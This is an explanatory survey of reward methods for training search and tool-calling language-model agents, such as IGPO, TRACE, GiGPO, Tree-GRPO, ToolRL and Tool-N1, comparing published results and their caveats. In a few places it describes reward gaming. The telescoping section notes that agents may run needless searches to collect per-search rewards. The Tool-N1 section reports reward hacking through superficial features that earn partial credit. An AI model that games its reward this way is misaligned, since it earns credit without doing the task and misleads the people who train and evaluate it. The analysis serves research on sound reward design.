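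$$c_k = \frac{\delta_k + 0.8\,\delta_{k+1} + 0.64\,\delta_{k+2}}{2.44}$$

Near the end of an episode, the average covers only the calls that remain. With this averaging, the first search in the example gets 0.84 instead of 0.25. The last three calls of an episode also receive a share of the ordinary GRPO advantage. TRACE multiplies the resulting turn credit by 0.2, without normalising it within the group, and adds it to the GRPO advantage of the whole episode. When all episodes in a group get the same reward, their GRPO advantage is zero and only the turn credit remains.

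Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions that each require at least two documents from a fixed corpus. They skipped the usual first stage of imitating recorded searches. The outcome reward was based on exact match, plus a small component for format. They tested on *BrowseComp-Plus*, which also has a fixed corpus, and on three benchmarks that need the open web (BrowseComp, GAIA and the Chinese xbench-DeepSearch). GSPO, one of the baselines, is similar to GRPO but compares the probabilities of whole sequences instead of single tokens.

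| Method | 4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 4B, average of four | 30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 30B, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

GRPO alone accounts for 22.8 points of the 4B model's 28.4-point rise, from 7.2 to 35.6, which is highlighted in the abstract. The turn credit adds the other 5.6 points. For the 30B model, it adds 2.9 points over the best baseline. TRACE also learned faster, and on BrowseComp-Plus the 30B model was better after 160 steps than the outcome-reward baseline was after 200.

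How progress was measured mattered somewhat. The 4B model scored 32.4 when the turn credit was the plain difference in log-probability and 35.5 when it was the log-ratio. These comparisons rest on single training runs, and Tao and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences.

### Telescoping and the shaping theorem

An agent that earns a reward for every helpful-looking search may learn to run more searches than it needs. One-step TRACE credits avoid this because their sum telescopes, meaning that each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

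$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\delta_k = (\ln d_0 - \ln d_1) + (\ln d_1 - \ln d_2) + \dots + (\ln d_{T-1} - \ln d_T) = \ln\frac{d_0}{d_T}$$

The total reward depends only on the model's starting and ending states. Ten searches that bring the model to a given state receive the same total reward as one search that gets there directly, and a later search that undoes a gain cancels the reward for it.

Rewards of this form have a long history. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add the reward

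$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, without changing which policies are optimal. Even a badly chosen potential can only slow learning down or speed it up. The theorem also has a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of hand-made bonuses to rewards that did not have this form.

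*TIPS*, a method from March 2026, stays within the theorem. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, take as the potential the log-probability of the gold answer under a recent copy of the policy, use a discount of 1, and set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. If $R$ is the final reward, $\alpha$ a scaling constant and $S_{k-1}$ the state before turn $k$, the rewards from turn $k$ onwards add up to

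$$R + \alpha\left[0 - \Phi(S_{k-1})\right] = R - \alpha\,\Phi(S_{k-1})$$

The extra term depends on the state at the start of the turn, not on what the model did during it, so it cannot change which action is best. A perfect value model would therefore subtract the term exactly, leaving the same update as without shaping. Any benefit must come from helping an imperfect value model learn.

Xie and colleagues do seem to have found a gain when training with PPO on the usual Wikipedia corpus. Average EM rose from a PPO baseline of 37.3% to 41.7% for a 7B instruct model, and from 30.2% to 33.6% for a 3B one. Jin and colleagues published higher PPO baselines, 38.5% and 32.5%, so the true gain may be smaller, especially at 3B.

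IGPO does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. In an episode of $T$ turns with answer score $R$, the unnormalised rewards from turn $t$ onwards add up to $R + p_{T-1} - p_{t-1}$. The term $p_{T-1}$, the probability just before the answer, does not cancel, so the agent is rewarded for gathering good evidence even if it then answers wrongly. This may well be useful, but it adds a second goal to the task.

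Normalisation within the group takes IGPO further from the theorem. If the rewards of all turns in the group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum becomes

$$\frac{R + p_{T-1} - p_{t-1} - (T-t+1)\,\mu}{\sigma}$$

The number of remaining turns now affects the total, because each extra turn subtracts $\mu/\sigma$ from it. This lowers the total when $\mu$ is positive. But $\mu$ can be negative if most searches in the group misled the model, and then even a useless extra turn increases the total. Normalising the gains separately from the answer scores has the same effect, with the mean of the gains in place of $\mu$. It also makes the balance between the two rewards vary from question to question.

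In IGPO's unnormalised sum, only $p_{t-1}$ differs between turns within an episode, so a search's credit depends on how likely the answer was before it, not on how much the search itself added. A useless search before the decisive one therefore gets as much credit as the decisive one, while a useless search after it gets less.

TRACE also gives up the guarantee. It rewards each call based on a window of three calls instead of everything that follows, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged credits no longer telescope exactly. They accept this so that an early search can get some of the credit for a later discovery.

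### When the signal misleads

The averaging can distort the credit badly. In one of Tao and colleagues' successful episodes, the question asks who managed the rail industry's suicide-prevention programme. The agent searched, opened two unhelpful pages and then opened the page that named Ian Stevens. They list the one-step credits, and the last column applies their averaging formula to them, leaving out the share of the GRPO advantage:

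| Tool call | One-step credit | Averaged credit |
|---|---|---|
| Search | +1.63 | +0.06 |
| Open an unhelpful page | −1.03 | +0.82 |
| Open another unhelpful page | −1.04 | +2.11 |
| Open the page with the answer | +6.05 | +6.05 |

The search gets almost no reward, while the two wasted calls are rewarded because they came shortly before the right one. Some of these errors should average out over many episodes, and the 4B model did need some look-ahead. It scored 30.0 on BrowseComp-Plus without the turn credit from the frozen model and 35.6 with the best look-ahead window, but only 28.9 with the longest.

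One-step credits have the opposite problem, since a turn can be useful without immediately making the answer more likely. Looking up Augusta Marie was a reasonable way to begin, and the next query built on what the model had read about her. But that turn received a credit of −0.39, which Wang and colleagues describe as a penalty for a failed retrieval.

Both methods can also penalize the wrong tokens. In one of TRACE's failed episodes, the agent had gathered enough evidence to conclude correctly that two women had a certain surname. It then looked for the name "Bush" on an incomplete page, found no match and concluded that the count was zero. The look-up received a credit of −4.05, although checking the page was harmless. The agent's mistake was to treat the missing name as proof, which it did only after it had written the look-up.

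These measurements depend on a model whose probabilities reflect the agent's progress. TIPS uses a copy of the policy, which Xie and colleagues replaced with other models that were at least as accurate. For the 7B policy, average EM fell from 41.7% to 30.0% with a Qwen3-4B model they had trained with TIPS, and to 29.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. Both results are well below the 37.3% of plain PPO. Evidently, a step that makes the answer more likely for one model doesn't always help another model find it.

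An old copy of the same model is less of a problem. TIPS did best when Xie and colleagues refreshed the copy about every 200 steps, but still beat PPO when they never refreshed it. TRACE did about equally well with the starting model as its frozen model (35.6) and with a checkpoint from step 200 (36.1).

Tao and colleagues also tested their signal on 830 recorded episodes. The summed credits had a correlation of 0.71 with whether the answer was correct, compared with 0.60 for plain differences in log-probability. But the one-step credits telescope, so their sum depends only on the start and end of each episode. The test is therefore evidence that the frozen model can judge a finished search, but not that it divides credit correctly among the calls.

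The most basic requirement is a gold answer that is the only correct one. A HotpotQA question asks for the author of *Childhood* without saying which of several books it means. The gold answer is Leo Tolstoy, but the model found a memoir of that title by Nathalie Sarraute, and IGPO gave the turn a reward of −0.81. An outcome reward would also have marked Sarraute wrong, but IGPO penalises the search as well. Wang and colleagues say such questions are the main reason IGPO sometimes does worse than GRPO. TIPS adds up the probabilities of all accepted answers, which helps with alternative spellings but not with correct answers missing from the dataset. The problem is worse for long outputs. A programming task may have many correct solutions, and Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of one solution would measure progress towards the others.

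### Dense rewards for exploring, sparse rewards for the goal

If a step-by-step reward can mislead, one option is to let it influence which episodes the model sees but not what counts as success. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, short for reward-swap policy optimisation, do this in a repeating cycle:

1. They train a copy of the agent on dense step rewards for three updates.
2. The copy generates episodes. The program discards their dense rewards, scores them by outcome alone and stores them.
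3. The original agent trains for three updates on outcome rewards. Seven eighths of the data are its own new episodes, and one eighth are the highest-scoring stored ones.

The dense rewards come from a separate 3B model that learned to divide an episode's final reward among its steps. The tasks are household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld) and purchases in a simulated web shop (WebShop), so they have no gold answer whose probability could be measured.

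With a 1.5B model and GRPO, the reward swap raised the success rate from 69.0% to 74.7% on ALFWorld and from 65.1% to 70.6% on WebShop, averaged over three seeds. With PPO, the WebShop rate rose from 57.3% to 69.3%. The gains were mostly smaller with a 7B model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the larger model finding a greater variety of successful episodes on its own. Some gains are also small compared with the variation between seeds. For example, GRPO's 5.7-point gain on ALFWorld is smaller than the 7.1-point standard deviation of the original 69.0%.

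When Liu and colleagues trained on dense rewards alone, those rewards kept rising, but the success rate on WebShop rose and then fell. Training on information gain alone worked much better for IGPO, perhaps because each gain is based on the gold answer rather than another model's estimate.

The copy's extra training could explain the improvement by itself, so Liu and colleagues also ran the cycle with the copy trained on outcome rewards, like the agent. This version reached only 64.1% on WebShop, slightly less than plain GRPO, so the dense rewards seem to lead to episodes that the agent would otherwise miss. With dense rewards, the agent also returned to identical states less often near the end of training, 623 times within a fixed window compared with 1,167 under GRPO.

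Information gain can guide exploration in a similar way. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that grows a tree of partial episodes and is more likely to continue those with a high information-gain score. More of a fixed budget of episodes therefore goes to promising searches.

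## Four reward methods compared under the same conditions

IGPO and TRACE each beat an outcome reward in their developers' own experiments, but the two groups used different models, questions and search engines. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, removed most such differences by retraining four methods with the same code, questions and corpus. The four methods were IGPO; Search-R1, which uses a plain outcome reward; and GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, which work out credit for individual steps from the final rewards alone.

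All four methods used GRPO, with eight episodes per question and at most four search turns per episode. The 9,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The test used 1,000 questions from each of these sets, 1,000 from PopQA and all 125 from Bamboogle. The averages weight every question equally, so Bamboogle hardly affects them.

The conditions were not quite identical. Zhao and colleagues set the learning rate separately for each method to prevent collapse. IGPO scored the final answer by token F1, while the other methods used exact match.

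### Comparing steps that start from the same point

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, noticed that episodes on the same task often pass through the same state. An agent in a simulated web shop, for instance, may see one page of search results several times and do something different each time. Their method, GiGPO, compares how those choices turned out. It first gives each action a discounted return,

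$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is 0.95. If the only reward comes at the end, an action's return shrinks by 5% for every further step the episode takes. GiGPO then normalises the returns of all actions taken from the same state, as GRPO does with whole episodes, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

In one example, the agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In another episode, it goes to the next page of results and fails. If the purchase earns 1, the return is 0.95 for opening the right item, 0.86 for opening the wrong one and 0 for going to the next page. The corresponding step advantages are 0.81, 0.60 and −1.41. These rank the three actions correctly, but opening the wrong item still gets a good deal of credit because the agent went back and bought the right one.

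Search results seldom match word for word, so for search agents Feng and colleagues treat two states as the same if their texts are more than 90% similar. A step whose state matches no other gets only the ordinary advantage. Their 7B model averaged 47.2% on the seven usual test sets, compared with Search-R1's published 38.5%. Over half of that difference comes from Bamboogle, where their model scored 68.9% and Search-R1 scored 36.8%.

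Tree-GRPO creates shared states on purpose. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build the episodes for each question in three steps:

1. The model generates two complete episodes, which become the trunks of two trees.
2. The program picks two random steps in each episode.
3. The model continues from each of these steps again, which adds two branches to each tree.

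This produces six episodes for roughly the cost of four, because a new branch starts halfway through on average.

Each episode's advantage is the sum of two GRPO advantages, one computed within its own tree and one across both trees. Suppose a tree's three episodes share their first search, and two of them end in a correct answer, giving within-tree advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. These add up to zero on the shared search, so the within-tree advantages only affect training on the steps after the branches separate.

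With only three episodes per tree, training collapsed when it used the within-tree comparison alone. With both comparisons, the average score on the four multi-hop sets rose from 31.8% to 36.8% for a 3B model and from 36.4% to 37.8% for a 7B model. Some of this gain comes from having more episodes, since the 3B model reached 33.8% with the comparison across trees alone. Zhao and colleagues list eight episodes per question as a common setting, so their comparison may give Tree-GRPO no benefit from using fewer resources per episode.

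### Questions whose evidence is missing

The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that most of these experiments search is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues checked it against the supporting documents that HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue list for their questions and found 295,331 documents missing. Evidence was missing for 3,321 of the 9,000 questions they used for training.

These questions can do harm only when the eight episodes in a group have mixed results, because a uniform group produces no update. During training, Search-R1 answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, including 831 that it answered correctly in all eight episodes. The remaining 866 groups, almost 10% of the training set, had mixed results and changed the model. The other three methods had between 698 and 890 such groups.

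Suppose that in two of eight episodes the model guesses the answer correctly from memory without searching, and in the other six it searches sensibly, finds nothing and answers wrongly. The guesses get an advantage of 1.73 and the searches get −0.58, so the update trains the model to guess instead of searching. If the model did search in the two correct episodes but still guessed the answer, the update reinforces queries that had nothing to do with the answer.

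The 1,697 are not necessarily all lucky guesses. A passage outside the official list may contain the same fact. Some questions are also easy to guess, such as yes/no questions, where eight random answers will almost always include a correct one. Models can also answer some questions from memory. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B, the main model in Zhao and colleagues' study, could answer 31.6% of HotpotQA questions and 12.1% of MuSiQue questions without searching, as graded by a judge model.

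Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to the corpus and retrained all four methods. The average EM scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Trained and tested on repaired corpus | Trained on original, tested on repaired | Trained on repaired, tested on original | Trained and tested on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5 | 43.7 | 39.9 | 36.2 |
| GiGPO | 47.2 | 44.1 | 37.8 | 36.9 |
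| IGPO | 49.1 | 43.7 | 40.5 | 36.4 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6 | 42.6 | 35.6 | 35.8 |

When tested on the repaired corpus, models trained on it scored 2 to 6 points higher than models trained on the original. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the corpus matters more than the method. That is true of Search-R1, GiGPO and IGPO, which finished within 2.3 points of each other and gained 3 to 6 points from training on the repaired corpus. But Tree-GRPO gained only 2 points, less than half the gap between its score and the best method's.

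With the original corpus in both training and testing, all four methods scored within about a point of each other, and Search-R1 fell from first place to third. Missing documents also lower published test scores. The Search-R1 model trained on the original corpus improved from 43.8% to 60.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, without retraining, when it searched the repaired one.

To check that the missing documents were responsible, Zhao and colleagues dropped the 3,321 affected questions and trained on the remaining 5,679 with each corpus. The choice of corpus then changed the scores by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. Every method did better than it had with all 9,000 questions on the original corpus, so including the unanswerable questions had hurt training. For Search-R1, removing them raised the score from 43.7% to about 46%. Training on all 9,000 with the missing documents restored raised it to 49.5%, so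 more than half of the total gain came from having more usable questions rather than from removing bad rewards.

Zhang and colleagues generated about 3,600 documents about fictional people and organisations and wrote questions about the links between them. A model can't know the answers from memory, so it has to search. They kept a link only if at least five of 15 test queries retrieved the right document. Their 7B base model averaged 58.6% on the seven usual test sets, compared with 56.6% for the best earlier agent they tested. The instruct model of the same size reached only 46.5%, so using questions that can't be answered from memory doesn't guarantee a good agent.

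### Accuracy in five settings

Zhao and colleagues trained three models on the repaired corpus with two ways of writing a search. In the Search-R1 format, the model puts one query between search tags. In the Hermes format, it writes a structured object in JSON, a common data format, with the name of the tool and its inputs. The table gives the average EM in percent, with the average number of search turns in brackets:

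| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 (1.7) | 47.2 (1.6) | 49.1 (3.0) | 44.6 (2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 (2.1) | 44.6 (1.6) | 33.8 (2.7) | 41.8 (2.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 tags | 42.4 (2.1) | 45.4 (1.6) | 42.9 (1.9) | 44.9 (2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 tags | 39.6 (2.1) | 41.2 (1.7) | 38.1 (2.0) | 41.3 (1.9) |
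| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 tags | 45.5 (2.0) | 43.5 (1.6) | 29.7 (1.0) | 40.5 (1.7) |

The plain outcome reward had the highest average in three of the five settings, but across all five it averaged 44.4%, the same as GiGPO. Tree-GRPO averaged 42.6% and IGPO 38.7%. These results give little reason to prefer the more complicated methods, but they don't show that step-by-step credit is harmful in general.

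Zhao and colleagues report one training run per setting, and small changes could change the methods' ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with search tags, Tree-GRPO came first when each batch held 32 questions and last when it held 64. Search-R1 rose from 39.6% to 44.9% with the same change. Zhao and colleagues tried five batch sizes with this model and five with Qwen3-8B in the Hermes format, and Search-R1 had the best average in seven of the ten combinations. This is stronger evidence for the outcome reward than the five settings alone.

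IGPO's scores varied most, from 49.1% on Qwen3-8B to 29.7% on the base model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weak model's probability for the gold answer is too noisy to measure progress. The scores on individual test sets point to a more specific failure, in which the base model learned to look up single facts but not to follow a chain of them. After training with IGPO, it ran exactly one search per question. That was enough for PopQA, where it scored 43.3%, the best of the four methods. On MuSiQue it scored 6.9%, compared with 25.2% for Search-R1.

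IGPO came last on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although its developers had reported a large gain on that model with live web search. A weak base model can't explain this result either, but the new search engine, the learning rate or a flaw in the reimplementation could. The same doubt applies to GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, since none of the original developers tuned their method for this comparison.

The format mattered about as much as the method. The Hermes format gave the higher score in six of eight comparisons. It raised Search-R1's score by 7.1 points on Qwen3-8B, moving it from last place to first, and by 5.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage to both models having learned this format in earlier training. But their Hermes tool also accepts several queries in one call and lets the model choose how many documents to retrieve, so it is more powerful as well as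 more familiar. The base model couldn't write valid JSON reliably, and all three attempts to train it with the Hermes format failed.

Step-by-step credit did help in the matched comparison by Huang and colleagues. Coverage credit on the query raised F1 on all seven test sets, by 4.8 points on the multi-hop questions. Their annotations showed which search had found the evidence, whereas GiGPO, Tree-GRPO and IGPO have to estimate a search's value from the final answers or the model's own probabilities.

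### How the rewards changed the searches

To see what the agents had learned, Zhao and colleagues ran the four Qwen3-8B models trained with the Hermes format on 2,000 new questions with known supporting documents. At each step, they also gave the search history so far to the untrained model and asked it for the next query. This shows whether training improved the queries themselves. Recall is the share of supporting documents a search retrieved, and overlap is the share of its results that earlier searches had already returned:

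| | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 64.0% | 63.5% | 66.1% | 59.5% |
| Search turns | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Recall, trained model | 37.2% | 49.6% | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Recall, untrained model | 41.7% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Overlap, trained model | 4.2% | 10.5% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Overlap, untrained model | 7.9% | 7.6% | 36.0% | 8.7% |

Only GiGPO improved recall, by almost 10 points. Search-R1 had the lowest recall but also repeated the fewest documents. Its answers were slightly more accurate than GiGPO's, so good individual searches are evidently not the only way to reach a correct answer.

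IGPO's 40% overlap may have occurred because there was little left to find by the third search. The untrained model repeated almost as many documents when it continued from the same histories. Tree-GRPO's overlap is more clearly a result of training, because the untrained model repeated only a third as much.

Zhao and colleagues attribute GiGPO's short episodes to its discount. Suppose eight episodes reach the same state and all end in a correct answer, but four answer at once and four search once more first. The ordinary GRPO advantages are all zero. The discounted returns are 1 for answering at once and 0.95 for searching again, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this gap into step advantages of +1 and −1. Training then discourages the extra search as strongly as if it had led to a wrong answer.

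The same comparison at the start of an episode favours first queries that lead to an answer quickly, which could explain the higher recall. The model may also have learned to put several queries into one call, which would raise recall per turn without improving any single query. Feng and colleagues also reported short episodes, with about 1.6 searches per multi-hop question, and credited GiGPO with suppressing repeated queries. In the new test, however, GiGPO's overlap was slightly higher than the untrained model's.

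IGPO rewards every search separately. Zhao and colleagues argue that when the final answer is wrong and earns almost nothing, these rewards dominate the update and encourage more searching. This explanation is incomplete, because normalising rewards within the group gives a negative reward to a search with a below-average gain.

IGPO didn't always lead to more searching. The Qwen3-8B model averaged 3.0 search turns with batches of 32 questions but only 1.5 with batches of 64. In the longer run, the average stayed at 3.0 even when the test allowed 32 turns. The model probably ran three searches whatever the question, just as the base model ran one.

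Neither Tree-GRPO nor Search-R1 uses a discount or a reward for each search, and both averaged about two turns. Ji and colleagues had found that Tree-GRPO increased tool calls from 2.4 to 3.0. In the new comparison, Tree-GRPO led to more search turns than Search-R1 in only one of the five settings.

### Raising the limit on search turns

If the agents lacked room to search, a higher limit should have helped. Zhao and colleagues retrained the Qwen3-8B models with limits of 8, 16 and 32 turns. With the same limit in training and testing, average EM in percent was as follows, again with the number of search turns in brackets:

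| Limit | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 turns | 49.5 (1.7) | 47.2 (1.6) | 49.1 (3.0) | 44.6 (2.1) |
| 8 turns | 44.3 (4.0) | 43.4 (1.4) | 45.2 (2.7) | 44.7 (2.0) |
| 16 turns | 37.9 (2.5) | 45.0 (1.6) | 42.2 (3.0) | 42.7 (1.7) |
| 32 turns | 43.3 (5.4) | 42.3 (1.4) | 44.9 (2.2) | 44.3 (2.5) |

Raising the limit from 4 to 32 turns lowered the scores of Search-R1, GiGPO and IGPO by 4 to 6 points and left Tree-GRPO's almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drops to unstable training on long episodes. That fits Search-R1, whose agent searched three times as much with the higher limit, but the GiGPO agent searched slightly less and still lost 5 points. Search-R1 also did worse with 16 turns than with 32, so scores don't fall steadily as the limit rises. With a single run per limit, some of the decline may be chance.

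The token limit may also have affected the results. The default response limit was 4,096 tokens, and it presumably applied here because Zhao and colleagues say they changed one factor at a time. If the limit included retrieved passages, as in the original Search-R1, an episode would have reached it long before the 32nd turn.

Agents that had learned to search for longer needed the extra turns at test time. Search-R1 trained with a limit of 32 turns scored 43.3% with that limit but 22.1% with a limit of four, presumably because it often ran out of turns before answering. GiGPO, which rarely used more than two turns, scored about the same with either limit. Raising the test limit above the training limit never added more than about half a point.

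Zhao and colleagues estimate that almost all of the questions can be answered within eight searches, so longer searches offered little gain. The experiment therefore doesn't show which reward would work best on research that needs dozens of searches. It also didn't directly test search on the open web, which would have been too expensive for the study's roughly 100 training runs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight episodes per question and three searches per episode, needs 720,000 calls to a commercial search engine and costs more than $500.

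## Exact match on the tool call: Tool-N1 and ToolRL

Training rewards a search agent for its answer. For agents that use other tools, such as a calendar or a weather service, training can instead compare the tool call itself with a reference. A tool call consists of a function name and arguments, each with a name and a value. If a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Paris in Celsius, the reference might be `get_forecast(city="Paris", unit="celsius")`.

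Tool calls are easier to compare than answers. A program parses the model's call and the reference call into structured data, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter. But a call can be partly right, for example with the right function and a wrong unit. In spring 2025, Tool-N1 and ToolRL came to opposite conclusions about whether training should give partial credit for such calls.

Tool-N1 and ToolRL both train on single turns. They cut recorded dialogues, mostly from the synthetic datasets ToolACE and xLAM, into steps. The model sees the recorded steps so far and predicts the next call. Each turn has its own reward, so credit doesn't have to be divided between turns. Computing the reward doesn't require running the tool.

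### Four ways to score a call

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, use a binary reward. If $a$ is the model's call and $a^*$ the reference, then

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the format is correct and } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The format is correct if the model puts its reasoning between one pair of tags and its call between another. The two calls are equal only if the function name and every argument match.

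Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, add a format score of 0 or 1 to a correctness score between −3 and 3. A turn can need several calls, so let $G$ be the set of reference calls and $P$ the set of predicted ones, with function names $N_G$ and $N_P$. The program pairs each reference call $g$ with a predicted call $p$ and computes

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}, \qquad r_{\text{keys}} = \sum_{g \in G} \frac{|\text{keys}(g) \cap \text{keys}(p)|}{|\text{keys}(g) \cup \text{keys}(p)|}, \qquad r_{\text{values}} = \sum_{g \in G}\; \sum_{k \in \text{keys}(g)} \mathbb{1}\big[g[k] = p[k]\big]$$

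where the keys are the argument names. It chooses the pairing with the highest total, divides by the largest possible total $S = 1 + |G| + \sum_g |\text{keys}(g)|$, and rescales the result:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{keys}} + r_{\text{values}}}{S} - 3$$

Suppose the model asks for the Paris forecast in Fahrenheit. It gets 1 for the name, 1 for the keys and 1 out of 2 for the values, so the correctness score is 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5. The format point brings the reward to 2.5 on a scale from −3 to 4. Tool-N1 and ToolRL both train with GRPO, which is unaffected by shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group in the same way, so this reward is equivalent to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

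Two papers from September 2026 use other forms of partial credit. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) gives 0.2 for a readable call, 0.3 for the function name and up to 0.5 for the arguments, in proportion to the share of correct values. It also makes small deductions for extra calls and arguments. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a gated reward, in which each level counts only if the earlier ones are right. It gives 0.4 for the right function, another 0.3 for a fully correct set of argument names and a final 0.3 for fully correct values. A small separate term covers the format.

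| The model's call | Binary | ToolRL (−3 to 4) | Weighted sum | Gated, without format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_forecast`, Paris, Celsius | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| `get_forecast`, Paris, Fahrenheit | 0 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| `get_forecast`, Paris, no unit | 0 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| `get_current_weather`, Paris, Celsius | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row illustrates Liu and colleagues' main objection to ToolRL. ToolRL's published formula scores the arguments regardless of which function they belong to, so the wrong function with the right arguments gets the same score as the right function with one wrong value. This can matter only when available tools share argument names, as these two do.

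### Why each group preferred its own reward

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 70,000 examples. They tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which has a "non-live" part with synthetic requests and a "live" part with requests from real users. For comparison, they gave wrong calls 0.2 for correct format, and in another run a further 0.2 for the right function name. Accuracy in percent was:

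| Reward | Non-live | Live | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| With credit for format | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| With credit for format and function name | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |
| Binary, no reasoning format required | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |

Tool-N1 attributes the lower scores with partial credit to reward hacking, in which the model learns superficial features that earn credit without getting the whole call right. The evidence for this is thin. Adding credit for the tool's name lowered the live score by 3 points but slightly raised the non-live score. Dropping the required reasoning format, which has nothing to do with partial credit, lowered the live score by more than partial credit did. Only one run is reported for each reward, so it is hard to say how much of any gap is due to chance.

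Qian and colleagues trained smaller models on 4,000 examples, with four attempts per example. They tested on BFCL V3, a version that also includes multi-turn tasks and requests that no available tool can handle. In one case, the user asks for the slope of a line and the only tool finds critical points of functions, so the model should answer without a call. To test their reward, they merged its parts step by step. Overall accuracy in percent was:

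| What earns credit | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of names, keys and values (ToolRL) | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Exact names, exact keys, single values | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
| Names, and each call's arguments as a whole | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| Only the complete set of calls | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

The 1.5B model's large apparent benefit from partial credit is mostly in refusing requests that no tool can handle. With the coarsest reward, its accuracy on these requests dropped from 56.44% to 12.24%, while its accuracy on non-live calls fell only from 77.96% to 76.44%. The model also refused less reliably when Qian and colleagues kept partial credit and only shrank the correctness score to a range of −1 to 1, which lowered accuracy on these requests to 16.44% and overall accuracy to 39.47%. At this size, almost any change to the reward seems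 to weaken the model's ability to refuse.

The Llama model provides better evidence for partial credit. Its accuracy on non-live calls fell from 74.38% to 52.00% under the coarsest reward, while its refusals hardly changed. Before training, it got only 17% of these calls right. The Qwen 3B model, which started at 43%, lost little accuracy under the same reward. This fits the pattern suggested by the search experiments, where exact match did worst when early successes were rare.

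The two sets of experiments overlap very little. Tool-N1 added credit for format and function names but never for arguments, which make up most of ToolRL's score. ToolRL removed the credit for partly correct calls but kept the format point, so even its coarsest reward is closer to the second row of the Tool-N1 table than to the binary reward. Neither paper trained a model with the other's full design. ToolRL also left its 7B model out of this comparison, and Tool-N1 didn't test on requests that need no tool.

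### The rewards compared on the same data

Liu and colleagues ran the missing comparison, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 4,000 ToolRL examples. They trained with each reward on all the examples, and again with a curriculum that selects examples by difficulty. The program estimates an example's difficulty from the rewards the model has recently earned on it. In each pass, it uses the examples close to the current average difficulty and adds some of the hardest remaining ones. They tested on BFCL V3 and API-Bank, a set of dialogues with 73 tools. Accuracy in percent was:

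| Reward | API-Bank, all examples | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL V3, all examples | BFCL V3, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 60.47 | 64.82 | 53.91 | 57.38 |
| ToolRL | 64.32 | 65.33 | 57.73 | 60.05 |
| Gated (MATCH) | 66.67 | 72.19 | 59.62 | 62.87 |

The order is the same in all four columns, so partial credit can help a 7B model too. Without the curriculum, the binary reward was worse than ToolRL at making calls, scoring 77.50% on non-live calls compared with 86.70%, but slightly better at refusing. Zhang and colleagues had reached 89.25% on much the same kind of calls with the binary reward and about 17 times as many examples. The amount of data therefore probably explains part of the disagreement, although nobody has varied it while holding everything else fixed.

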